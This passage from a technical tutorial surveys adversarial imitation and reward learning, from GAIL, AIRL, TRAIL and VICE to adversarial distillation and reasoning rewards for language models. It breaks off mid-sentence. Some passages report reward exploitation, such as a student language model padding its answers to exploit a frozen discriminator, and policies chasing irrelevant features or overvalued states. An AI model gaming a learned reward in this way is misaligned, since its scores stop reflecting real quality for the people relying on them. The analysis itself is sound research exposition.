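where the second term used to be zero. With D = ½ everywhere and γ = 0.99, finishing in 10 steps is now worth 69, exactly as much as never finishing. Any preference has to come from the data. If the expert finishes while the policy dawdles, the absorbing state is more common in the demonstrations and gets a high score. If the expert keeps hopping while the policy falls, the state gets a low score. In practice, Kostrikov and colleagues let the Q-function learn this value, because plugging in the formula was much less stable.

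They tested the correction with 600 human demonstrations on a simulated arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. The policy failed completely when trained with the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing states. With the correction, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) provide broader evidence in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, which covers over 50 design choices, ten control tasks and more than 500,000 trained agents. Without an absorbing state, the reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives on the five tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer. Its advantage disappeared when they added an absorbing state, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from rewarding the policy for surviving.

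Giving every episode the same length also removes the bias, where the task allows it. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) instead rewards the policy only at the last step, using a discriminator with memory that scores the whole episode. But a single reward per episode makes it harder to tell which actions helped, as in GAN-GCL.

Rewards that are never negative are still used. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) trains legged robots with an imitation reward of 1 − ¼(D − 1)², with a floor of zero, where D is an unrestricted score. A score of 0 already gives a reward of 0.75 per step. This suits a robot that should keep walking, but the same formula would reward a mug-pushing arm for delaying. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) searches for the formula itself, using a language model to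 propose new ones by combining earlier candidates. The search favors training stability and final performance, so the formula it finds could inherit a survival bias from the tasks used to score candidates.

### Separating the data by the wrong feature

An untrained policy differs from the expert in obvious ways, such as never touching the mug. As the policy improves, these differences shrink, and the discriminator has to rely more on other differences between the two datasets, such as the lighting or the mug's starting position.

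Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using simulated robot arms and camera images. They collected 100 human demonstrations per task and scored the policy by the number of steps it spent with the task solved, up to 200 per episode. On one task, lifting a red block, GAIL with a modification called early stopping (explained below) did well, but it failed when the researchers added two irrelevant blocks. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations and classified any other arrangement as the policy's. The policy couldn't control the starting arrangement, so it learned little from the reward about how to lift.

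Two further tests support this explanation. In one, the researchers started the policy's training episodes from arrangements that appeared in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use positions to tell the two apart, and performance improved a lot. In the other, they recorded 25 extra demonstrations that the discriminator had not trained on. The discriminator scored the training demonstrations near 1 but the new ones below 0.5, classifying expert behaviour as the policy's.

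The proposed method, TRAIL, collects images that contain almost no task-related behaviour, by default the first ten frames of expert and policy episodes. Any difference between the expert and policy frames in this set must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL subtracts their classification objective from the total, which pushes the discriminator to unlearn the difference. TRAIL also uses early stopping, which restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten consecutive steps. This keeps successful behaviour out of the negative examples, so the discriminator can still use success to recognise the expert.

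| | Lift | Lift with two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 30 |
| TRAIL | about 155 | about 180 |
| TRAIL without image augmentation | about 165 | about 10 |

These are the best scores in the first 12 hours of training. TRAIL also failed without random changes to brightness, cropping and so on (bottom row). Żołna and colleagues also changed the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations to imitate the wear on a real robot. GAIL with early stopping got worse, while TRAIL still solved the task.

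Early frames show only the differences that exist at the start. If the operator bumped the camera halfway through each recording, the first ten frames wouldn't show it. Using more frames helps at first, but performance declined gradually beyond 20, presumably because later frames contain behaviour that matters.

Even an uninformative discriminator can produce a partly successful policy. Żołna and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every frame from the policy, however well the policy performed. The policy could still learn because the algorithm also replayed the demonstrations. On the simple lifting task it reached about half of TRAIL's score, but with the extra blocks it learned nothing useful.

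When the policy can influence an irrelevant feature, it may start to pursue that feature. If the operator always held the gripper at a slight tilt, a policy could earn reward by tilting the gripper. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that training may then converge to states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour. It proposes penalising features whose relation to the expert label changes between parts of the data. This can only work if that relation changes, so the penalty would miss a tilt that appears in every demonstration.

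### When the discriminator is too accurate

If the expert's data and the policy's data don't overlap, a discriminator can separate them perfectly and give nearly the same output to everything the policy does. Suppose a hopeless attempt gets D = 0.001 and a slightly better one gets D = 0.002. If the reward is −log(1 − D), the two attempts receive about 0.001 and 0.002, a difference too small to guide the policy much. The log-odds are −6.9 and −6.2, which differ enough to be usable, but values this extreme may depend more on how long the discriminator has trained than on how good the attempt was. The usual symptom is a discriminator with almost perfect accuracy and a policy that has stopped improving.

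An overconfident discriminator can also score poor transitions too highly. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes discriminators that give such transitions a score near 1 early in training. At D = 0.999, the reward −log(1 − D) is 6.9, ten times its value at D = ½, and one such spike can destabilise the next policy update. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) examines a related instability in the type of discriminator used for legged robots. It points out that each policy update can lead to states outside both the expert's data and the policy's earlier data, where the score is arbitrary. In one test, the discriminator kept training while the policy stayed fixed, to measure how much the reward varies without any change in behaviour.

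Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much information the discriminator gets. An encoder turns each input x into a random code z, and the discriminator works from z alone. Training requires

average KL( E(z|x) ‖ N(0, I) ) ≤ I_c.

The left-hand side measures how far the codes depart from pure noise, and is an upper bound on the information they carry about x. A multiplier β enforces the limit, rising when the left-hand side exceeds it and falling when the left-hand side is below it. Telling two equally common classes apart perfectly takes one bit, so a lower limit forces some mistakes. At a limit of half a bit, the discriminator must misclassify at least 11% of the examples. The two classes therefore overlap, and the score rises gradually as behaviour improves.

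Peng and colleagues used the bottleneck to teach a simulated humanoid acrobatic skills, each from a single motion-capture clip. They also tried a gradient penalty, which penalises the discriminator when its output changes steeply with its input. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
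| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| GAIL, bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| GAIL, both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck helped most on the acrobatic skills and barely helped on running. But when the demonstration was a video of a simulated runner, only the version with the bottleneck learned to run. Its discriminator was sensitive to coherent image regions around the character, while the sensitivity of plain GAIL's discriminator showed less structure.

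A bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator keeps, but doesn't ensure that the information is relevant. The gripper's colour alone separates expert data from policy data, so a discriminator with a tight bottleneck could keep the colour and discard the movement. Żołna and colleagues warn of the same problem with strong regularisation when the irrelevant feature is easier to learn.

Orsini and colleagues found less difference between remedies. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer of the network can amplify changes in its input, did best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay came close. Dropout and weight decay are standard in supervised learning, but hardly anyone had used them for this purpose. On the four easiest tasks, the discriminator did very well without any of these methods. Its best learning rate was then 0.000001, more than a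 hundred times lower than the policy's, so slow training seems to act as a form of regularisation.

The same study tested two parts of AIRL's discriminator. The shaping term made little difference to imitation. The log π(a|s) term made imitation significantly worse, mainly because it worked badly with SAC's use of old data. Neither test measured the quality of the learned reward, which those parts are meant to improve. Orsini and colleagues also ranked settings by the true reward, which isn't available in a real application.

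### Human demonstrations

Most benchmarks use demonstrations from a trained policy, which doesn't pause the way people do when they stop to think. These pauses can make doing nothing the most common action in a state and the useful action rare. Orsini and colleagues compared human demonstrations with those from trained policies on two simulated tasks, in which a robotic hand opens a door or hammers a nail.

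The discriminator needed more regularisation, a smaller network and a lower learning rate with human demonstrations than with synthetic ones, which suggests that people's quirks are easier to overfit. Giving it the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped with synthetic demonstrations but hurt with human ones. The best reward formula also changed, from AIRL's log-odds for synthetic demonstrations to −log(1 − D) for human ones.

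Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is related to what each formula penalises. With an ideal discriminator, a policy trained on the log-odds minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy to the expert, which is infinite if the policy visits any state that the expert never does. A policy trained on the other formula minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In these tasks the human could stop when finished, but the policy had to act for all 200 steps, so it inevitably behaved in ways that no person had demonstrated. A bounded penalty for that behaviour does less damage.

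Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and the scores aren't a perfect measure of imitation. The door task gives the highest reward for a fully open door, while a person might stop a little earlier, and some of the hammer demonstrations appear to be failures. Still, the reversal is a good reason to distrust settings chosen on synthetic demonstrations. It affects AIRL in particular, because AIRL uses the formula that did worse with human demonstrations.

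### Training again on a saved reward

Once the reward is frozen, it is no longer updated to close loopholes as the policy finds them. Suppose the expert pushes the mug at 20 centimetres per second and every policy so far has pushed more slowly. The reward may now be higher for faster pushes. A new policy that pushes at a metre per second could get a very high score for launching the mug off the table, because no training example had that speed.

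The discriminator can also forget the mistakes of early policies, which Fu and colleagues tried to prevent by keeping old negatives. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) reports a clear case in HalfCheetah. GAIL's final discriminator gave higher rewards to data with low true returns than to data with high ones, which misleads a new policy from the start.

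Luo and colleagues build the reward from an ensemble of discriminators saved throughout training, so that some of them still detect early mistakes. They also remove information about the dynamics from the inputs to prevent the shaping failure described in the previous section. On four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, their rewards agreed better with the true reward and led to higher returns than those from earlier methods. Orsini and colleagues also found that the largest possible store of old negatives worked best, though they tested only imitation.

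Peng and colleagues tested AIRL more directly by learning a reward in one maze and then using it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. They used the C-maze from the original AIRL experiments and an S-maze with two internal walls. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the true return over five runs.

| Reward | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
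| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| AIRL, encoder without information limit | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| AIRL, bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| AIRL, bottleneck and gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the C-maze, plain AIRL sometimes learned a reward that overfit the training maze, and either remedy made transfer more reliable. In the S-maze, training was too unstable for AIRL to learn a meaningful reward, and only the two remedies together worked consistently. The information limit explains little of the gain in the S-maze, because the encoder without it scored 62, well within the spread of the runs with it.

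Changing the maze also changes the dynamics, so shaping may account for part of these failures. This doesn't apply to the MountainCar result of Silue and colleagues, because the new policy failed in the same environment where AIRL had learned the reward. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with PPO followed by SAC, so a saved reward can still work with a different optimiser. None of these experiments shows how often a failed policy had found an overvalued state and how often the reward was too flat or distorted to learn from.

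Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, change what the discriminator classifies. Instead of separating the expert from the policy, it separates successful trajectories from failed ones, using a signal from the environment that reports success. The two classes remain different however good the policy becomes, and a store of past attempts keeps old failures in the training data. For tasks with several stages, such as grasping a cabinet door and then opening it, Mu and colleagues train one discriminator per stage and define the reward in stage k as

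R(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(Dₖ(s′)),

where Dₖ here is an unrestricted score. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so any state in a later stage earns more than any state in an earlier one.

Mu and colleagues reused the rewards to train new policies on unseen objects, across more than 1,000 variants of three robot manipulation tasks. The policies learned faster and performed better than those trained with the success signal alone, and on some tasks they matched policies trained with hand-written rewards. For comparison, Mu and colleagues gave GAIL the same stage information. GAIL succeeded while its discriminator was still training, but its saved reward failed when reused.

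The method needs reliable tests for success and for each stage during reward learning, and it needs the stage tests again when training on the saved reward. For the cabinet door, two yes-or-no checks replace more than 100 lines of reward code. The formula could also bring back the survival bias if success ended the episode, because a policy waiting in stage 2 would receive a reward of about 2 at every step, while finishing would give it about 3 only once.

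## Adversarial reward learning for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action only appends its token to the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The expert data are answers written by people or a stronger model, sometimes with the reasoning that led to them.

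This setting suits AIRL in some ways. The maximum-entropy formula for trajectories is exact, and the token probabilities that AIRL's discriminator needs are available from the model. But the proof that AIRL recovers the true reward doesn't apply. Each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so no chain of shared predecessors connects unrelated texts, and decomposability fails. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state doesn't help, because each new state contains the token just chosen. These failures matter less than they would for a robot, because appending a token always works the same way, so the dynamics can't change after training even if the prompts or the model do.

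An entropy bonus is also a poor fit, since a model that picks tokens at random writes gibberish. Most systems instead penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model they started from. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy for a reward r is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where x is the prompt and y is the answer. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, show that fitting r to expert answers by maximum likelihood then gives the familiar gradient, the expert's average of ∇r minus the policy's, divided by β.

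Language models usually learn from written answers through supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning for text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries to go beyond this with inverse soft Q-learning, which fits a Q-function and derives the reward from it. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) treats fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning. The log-probabilities of a fine-tuned model are already a valid reward for each token, just as log π was for the taxi drivers. The method extracts this reward, uses shaping to remove the value term, and trains the model further on the result. This needs no discriminator, but the reward contains only what the model has already learned from fine-tuning.

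### Distilling a stronger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If the owner sells access only to the teacher's text, the standard method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. The preprint *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which adds a discriminator.

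The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole answer a single score, D. For a teacher's answer y_T and a student's answer y_S to the same prompt, it minimises

−log σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The student's reward is D(y_S). Ye and colleagues train the student with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which here samples a group of eight answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more likely.

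The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students had 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded each answer against a reference answer, with 50 meaning equal quality. On held-out chat prompts, the 14B student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning helped little or made the students worse, but GAD still improved them. In almost every comparison, human annotators preferred GAD's answers more than half the time.

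The student and discriminator need to be well matched. When Ye and colleagues skipped the discriminator's warm-up, the 7B student scored 49.0, just below the 49.2 from fine-tuning alone. A 3B student also did worse with a 7B discriminator than with a 3B one.

In another preprint, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) retrained both methods and graded the answers with three other models. GAD's average lead over fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge. So a second group also found that GAD did better on average, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

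Ma and colleagues also derive the ideal score,

D(x, y) = log p_T(y|x) − log q(y|x) + c(x),

where p_T is the teacher's distribution, q is the distribution of the negative examples and c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Suppose the teacher answers directly 80% of the time and rambles otherwise, while the student does the reverse. The direct answer then scores log 16 ≈ 2.77 higher. If the student comes to match the teacher, the difference vanishes, so the final score is no use for training another student, as with GAIL.

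To stabilize training, they draw half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, much as Fu and colleagues kept old negatives. The student still trains only on fresh answers. The pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD for both students and all three judges. In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance six times without the pool and once with it.

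*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, identifies a different weakness. The discriminator learns to rank the teacher's answers above the student's, but GRPO needs a ranking among the student's own answers. For any given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. Since GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, two answers with scores of 0.001 and −0.001 affect training almost as much as two with scores of 5 and −5, even if the difference is noise.

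In a GAD run with a 3B student, the standard deviation of scores within a group was below 15% of the overall standard deviation for about 8.5% of the groups. Cui and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each group's sorted scores toward the spacing of a normal distribution. This keeps the scores apart, but it doesn't ensure that the better answer gets the higher score, and it also separates the scores of equally good answers.

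### Learning to reason without a checker

Reinforcement learning has improved language models' reasoning mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. Cai and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) developed RARO to train reasoning from questions and expert answers alone.

The policy generates its reasoning and then an answer. A critic, acting as the discriminator, receives the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, but not the policy's reasoning. It generates its own reasoning about which answer is the expert's, then picks one or outputs a tie. The same network serves as both policy and critic, and GRPO trains it in both roles.

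On the maths tasks, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic labels its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The critic receives 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so its expected reward is higher for declaring a tie whenever its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess between two equally good answers, which would make the policy's reward noisy.

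The table shows accuracy in percent, except for poetry, where it shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's. In Countdown, the model must write an expression that combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of varied maths problems.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Best alternative without a checker | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
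| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

RARO beat every method that had no checker, but on DeepMath it stayed 7 to 10 points behind training with one. The maths results are also limited evidence about tasks without checkers, because the critic is given a correct answer alongside the policy's and can learn to do much of a checker's job by comparing the two. Poetry is a better test, since a good poem need not resemble the expert's, but GPT-5 was the only judge of the poems, and the policy's and critic's rewards oscillated during training.

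The critic must also keep recognizing strategies the policy used earlier, so half of its training examples come from a store of past answers. Without this store, the policy cycled through strategies that the critic misjudged, and the critic eventually labeled every comparison a tie. Removing the store lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as fine-tuning.

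After training, Cai and colleagues used the critic to choose among 16 answers to each question in a knockout tournament, with four votes per match. This raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4% on DeepMath at 7B, and from 54.4% to 75.0% on Countdown. For poetry at 7B, the win rate stayed at 25.0%. Each match compared two of the model's own answers, whereas in training one answer was always the expert's. The critic's judgement carried over to this comparison in maths, but apparently much less in poetry.

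### Scoring the reasoning itself

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025, preprint) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier on each token given the text before it and uses its log-odds as the reward, as AIRL does. The sparse version scores only the last token, the interval version every fifteenth token, and the dense version every token. GRPO then uses the average reward over the tokens in each answer.

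GAD and RARO label text by who wrote it, but R-AIRL's positive examples are the expert's texts and any of the policy's texts whose final answer matches the expert's. Its negative examples are the policy's texts with a different final answer and expert texts with deliberate errors, such as a changed number. The two classes therefore stay different however good the policy becomes, as they did when Mu and colleagues separated successes from failures.

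On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the sparse version improved on fine-tuning by a wide margin for all three models.

| Model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL, sparse | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |

Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier. But if the expert's answers are correct, matching them is almost the same as verifying the answer, so results close to those with a verifier aren't surprising. On the other two benchmarks, medicine and general science, the sparse version beat fine-tuning in four of six cases, but by at most 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Llama3.1-8B did worse on both.

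Dense rewards were less stable. They reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K to 38.4%, far below what fine-tuning achieved. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that scoring every token amplifies the classifier's mistakes. They also warn that the learned reward can keep rising while accuracy does not.

The final reward was useful for choosing among answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 samples beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings, with a median gain of 2.5 percentage points. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the model that dense training had damaged, but that model still reached only 55.7%. With more samples, choosing the most common answer also worked well, and weighting each answer's votes by the reward worked best overall. Rewards learned with other models or on other datasets also helped rank the answers of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

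To test whether the reward can locate mistakes, the researchers inserted one arithmetic error into each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. With Llama3.1-8B, the dense version placed the error within one token 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance. The interval version placed it within seven tokens 86.1% of the time, against 56% by chance. These results are promising, but the inserted errors were of the same kinds as those in the classifier's training data. The evidence that the reward can locate mistakes models make naturally is limited to a handful of worked examples.

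### What is left of AIRL

| | AIRL | GAD | RARO | R-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | State and action | Whole answer | Pair of answers | Token in context |
| Policy's probability in the discriminator | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shaping term | In the transferable version | No | No | No |
| Policy's reward | Log-odds | Raw score | Critic's verdict | Log-odds |
| Use after training | Training a new policy | None reported | Choosing answers | Choosing answers, locating errors |

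Despite its name, R-AIRL keeps only AIRL's formula for the reward. GAD, RARO and R-AIRL all leave out the policy's probability, the part of the discriminator that keeps AIRL's f informative when the policy matches the expert. This makes GAD and RARO closer to GAIL, while R-AIRL's reward stays informative because of its labels. None of the three papers reports training a new model on the final reward from adversarial training.

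In a related test, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator against a fixed student, froze it, and then trained the student on its score. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the score with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the chat test set. Training with GAD's continually updated discriminator showed no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

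### Length, format and house style

A discriminator can learn to tell a teacher's responses from a student's without judging which are correct. The teacher's typical length, headings and opening phrases may identify it more easily than the accuracy of its answers, and a student can copy these features without learning anything else. In distillation this is partly intended, since the aim is to imitate the teacher. Ye and colleagues credit GAD with capturing the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". They found that the fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did but scored lower, so GAD does not simply teach the student to copy phrases.

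Length could explain some of GAD's lead. On the chat test set, the 14B student's answers averaged 322 tokens before training, 319 after fine-tuning and 439 after GAD, a third longer than the teacher's. GPT-4o's grading instructions included "level of detail", which may favour longer answers. Ye and colleagues also chose checkpoints by GPT-4o score from those whose answers had an acceptable length, so the researchers partly controlled length themselves. They don't report a comparison at equal length.

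Fanconi and colleagues measured the problem more directly, using a 3B model on GSM8K and the interval version of their reward. Without the rule that matches final answers, the reward's correlation with correctness was only 0.18, and the trained policy solved 31% of the problems. With the rule, the correlation rose to 0.47 and accuracy to 56%. Adding expert texts with deliberate errors to the negative class raised the correlation with correctness to 0.54 and cut the correlation with format from 0.28 to 0.11. These texts keep the expert's style, so style no longer identifies a positive example. The policy's accuracy stayed at 56%, but the gain from choosing among its answers rose from 8 to 18 points.

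This is one preprint's result for one small model on one dataset, and the remedy requires final answers that can be compared. Averaging the reward over tokens, as R-AIRL does, removes the direct incentive to write more, though padding still raises the reward if it scores above the answer's average. RARO excludes overlong texts from training and hides the reasoning from its critic, so the critic can't use the style of the reasoning as a clue. The critic still sees the answers, however, and in a poem or a chat reply, style is hard to separate from quality.

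## Learning from goal images with VICE

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, which learns a reward from examples of the finished task. VICE reuses most of AIRL's method but gives the reward a different meaning.

### Reward as the probability of an event

An event is a yes-or-no variable e that equals 1 when something the engineer wants is happening, such as the mug being on the coaster. VICE defines the reward as the log-probability of the event:

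r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a).

A probability of 1 gives a reward of 0, a probability of 0.1 gives −2.3, and 0.01 gives −4.6. The engineer no longer has to decide how many points a finished task is worth, and a classifier can estimate the probability from examples.

VICE builds on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as inferring unknown quantities from known ones. In Levine's tutorial, every time step has a binary "optimality" variable, which equals 1 with probability exp r(s, a). We then suppose that all these variables equal 1 and infer which actions probably led to that. VICE replaces optimality with an event that a person can recognise.

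The calculation passes numbers called backward messages from the last step to the first. The message β(s, a) is the probability that the events turn out as required from now on, given the current state and action. Averaging it over actions gives β(s). The average uses a prior, the probability of each action before we know anything about the outcome, which is usually uniform. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

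p(a | s, events as required) = p(a|s) β(s, a) / β(s).

Suppose a gentle push has β = 0.6 and a hard push has β = 0.2. With a uniform prior, β(s) is 0.4, and the policy chooses the gentle push 75% of the time. If we write Q for log β(s, a) and V for log β(s), this policy is the soft-optimal policy exp(Q − V) from the first section, apart from a constant factor from the prior.

### Every step, one step or any step

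The probability of an event at each step doesn't define a task, because the engineer may want the event to last or only need it to happen once. Fu, Singh and colleagues call each such requirement a query.

The ALL query requires the event at every step, which suits keeping a robot balanced or respecting a safety limit. The event has to happen now and keep happening, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add:

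Q(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)].

The ANY query requires the event at least once, which suits reaching a place. Either the event happens now, or it doesn't and happens later:

Q(s, a) = log( p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) E[exp V(s′)] ).

The AT query requires the event to happen at one chosen step. That step contributes log p(e = 1 | s, a), and each earlier step contributes only log E[exp V(s′)].

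Which plan is better can depend on the query. For example, two plans might each last ten steps. Plan A holds the mug near the edge of the coaster, where the event has a probability of 0.1 at every step. Plan B pushes the mug straight across the coaster, so the event has a probability of 0.9 at one step and 0.01 at the other nine.

| Query | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANY | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91 | B |
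| ALL | 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9 × 0.01⁹ = 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | A |
| AT, at B's best step | 0.1 | 0.9 | B |
| AT, at any other step | 0.1 | 0.01 | A |

Under ALL, one good step can't make up for nine bad ones. A plan that gets the mug onto the coaster and leaves it there can still earn a higher total reward than plan A, which hovers at the edge, if the approach is short enough. If the approach takes four steps with a probability of 0.01 each and the other six steps have a probability of 0.9, the total is −19.1, against −23.0 for plan A. If the approach takes five steps, the total falls to −23.6, which is lower than plan A's.

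The ANY query gives no advantage to finishing early over finishing late. A discount would favor finishing early because, as Levine notes, discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at every step.

Both backup equations contain E[exp V(s′)], the average that made flinging the mug look attractive in the first section. This average makes sense when rewards are log-probabilities, because it is then the probability of success averaged over the possible outcomes. If flinging the mug works one time in 20 and a feeble push works one time in 150, flinging really is the better way to make the event happen.

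Levine's correction averages V(s′) instead, which can undervalue actions that are likely to produce the event. Suppose one push succeeds 95% of the time and otherwise sends the mug somewhere with a success probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Its average log-probability is −23. A push that always leaves a success probability of 0.001 scores −6.9, so the corrected backup ranks the second push higher. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024) show that researchers have used "planning as inference" for several different calculations, and that the earlier ones are adequate only when the environment has little randomness.

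### Why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs demonstrations

In maximum-entropy IRL with deterministic dynamics, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the reward at each step is log p(e = 1 | s, a), that exponential is the product of the event probabilities over all steps. So this is the distribution over trajectories, given that the event happens at every step, which is the ALL query.

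Fitting a reward under ALL thus treats each step of a demonstration as an occurrence of the event, so the engineer has to supply every step. The event also becomes something like "this is what the expert would do here", because "the mug is on the coaster" is false for most of the recording.

Under AT, only the chosen step involves the unknown event probability. Let θ be the parameters of the estimate. The log-likelihood of the examples then has the gradient

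E_examples[∇ log p_θ(e = 1 | s, a)] − E_model[∇ log p_θ(e = 1 | s, a)],

where the second average is over the states and actions that the model expects at that step, given that the event occurs. This is the familiar maximum-entropy gradient for a single moment. The probability of reaching a state under the prior doesn't depend on θ, so the steps before the event drop out. ANY leaves the time of the event open, and an example is a state and action from whichever step it happened at. For both queries, examples of the outcome are enough.

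### The training loop

VICE alternates between the classifier and the policy:

1. Gather examples of success, each consisting of a state and an action.
2. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
3. Train a discriminator by logistic regression, with the success examples as positives and the policy's data as negatives.
4. Use log D − log(1 − D) as the new estimate of log p(e = 1 | s, a).
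5. Improve the policy on this estimate under the chosen query, and return to step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 come from AIRL, including the discriminator, which contains the policy's action probability. The positive examples and the choice of query in step 5 are new. Under the ALL query, a trajectory's score is the sum of its log-probabilities, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Under the ANY query, it is the log-probability that the event happened at least once, log(1 − Π(1 − pₜ)), where pₜ is the event's probability at step t.

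Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, describe VICE as the same algorithm as AIRL, applied to success examples. That is accurate for the ALL query, but under the ANY query the policy optimizes a different objective.

Step 4 doesn't quite match the theory. A NIPS reviewer of *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) observed that the theorems use log p(e = 1), while the algorithm uses the difference between two logarithms. The reviewer also asked whether the discriminator contained the policy's probability, and raised the paper's score after the authors replied. With AIRL's discriminator, the difference equals f − log π, so the learned function f replaces log p(e = 1).

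This works for ALL, because adding a constant to f changes nothing when every episode has the same length. ANY needs actual probabilities, since its formula uses p(e = 0) = 1 − p(e = 1), but f can be positive, which would imply a probability above 1. The scale also affects the ranking under ANY. If we divide every probability in the ten-step example by 100, plan A still scores higher under ALL by the same factor. Under ANY, however, plan A now has a probability of 0.00996 and plan B 0.00989, so plan A ranks first instead of plan B.

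### What the success examples leave open

Collecting more photographs doesn't fix the scale. Eysenbach and colleagues write the probability that a state solves the task as

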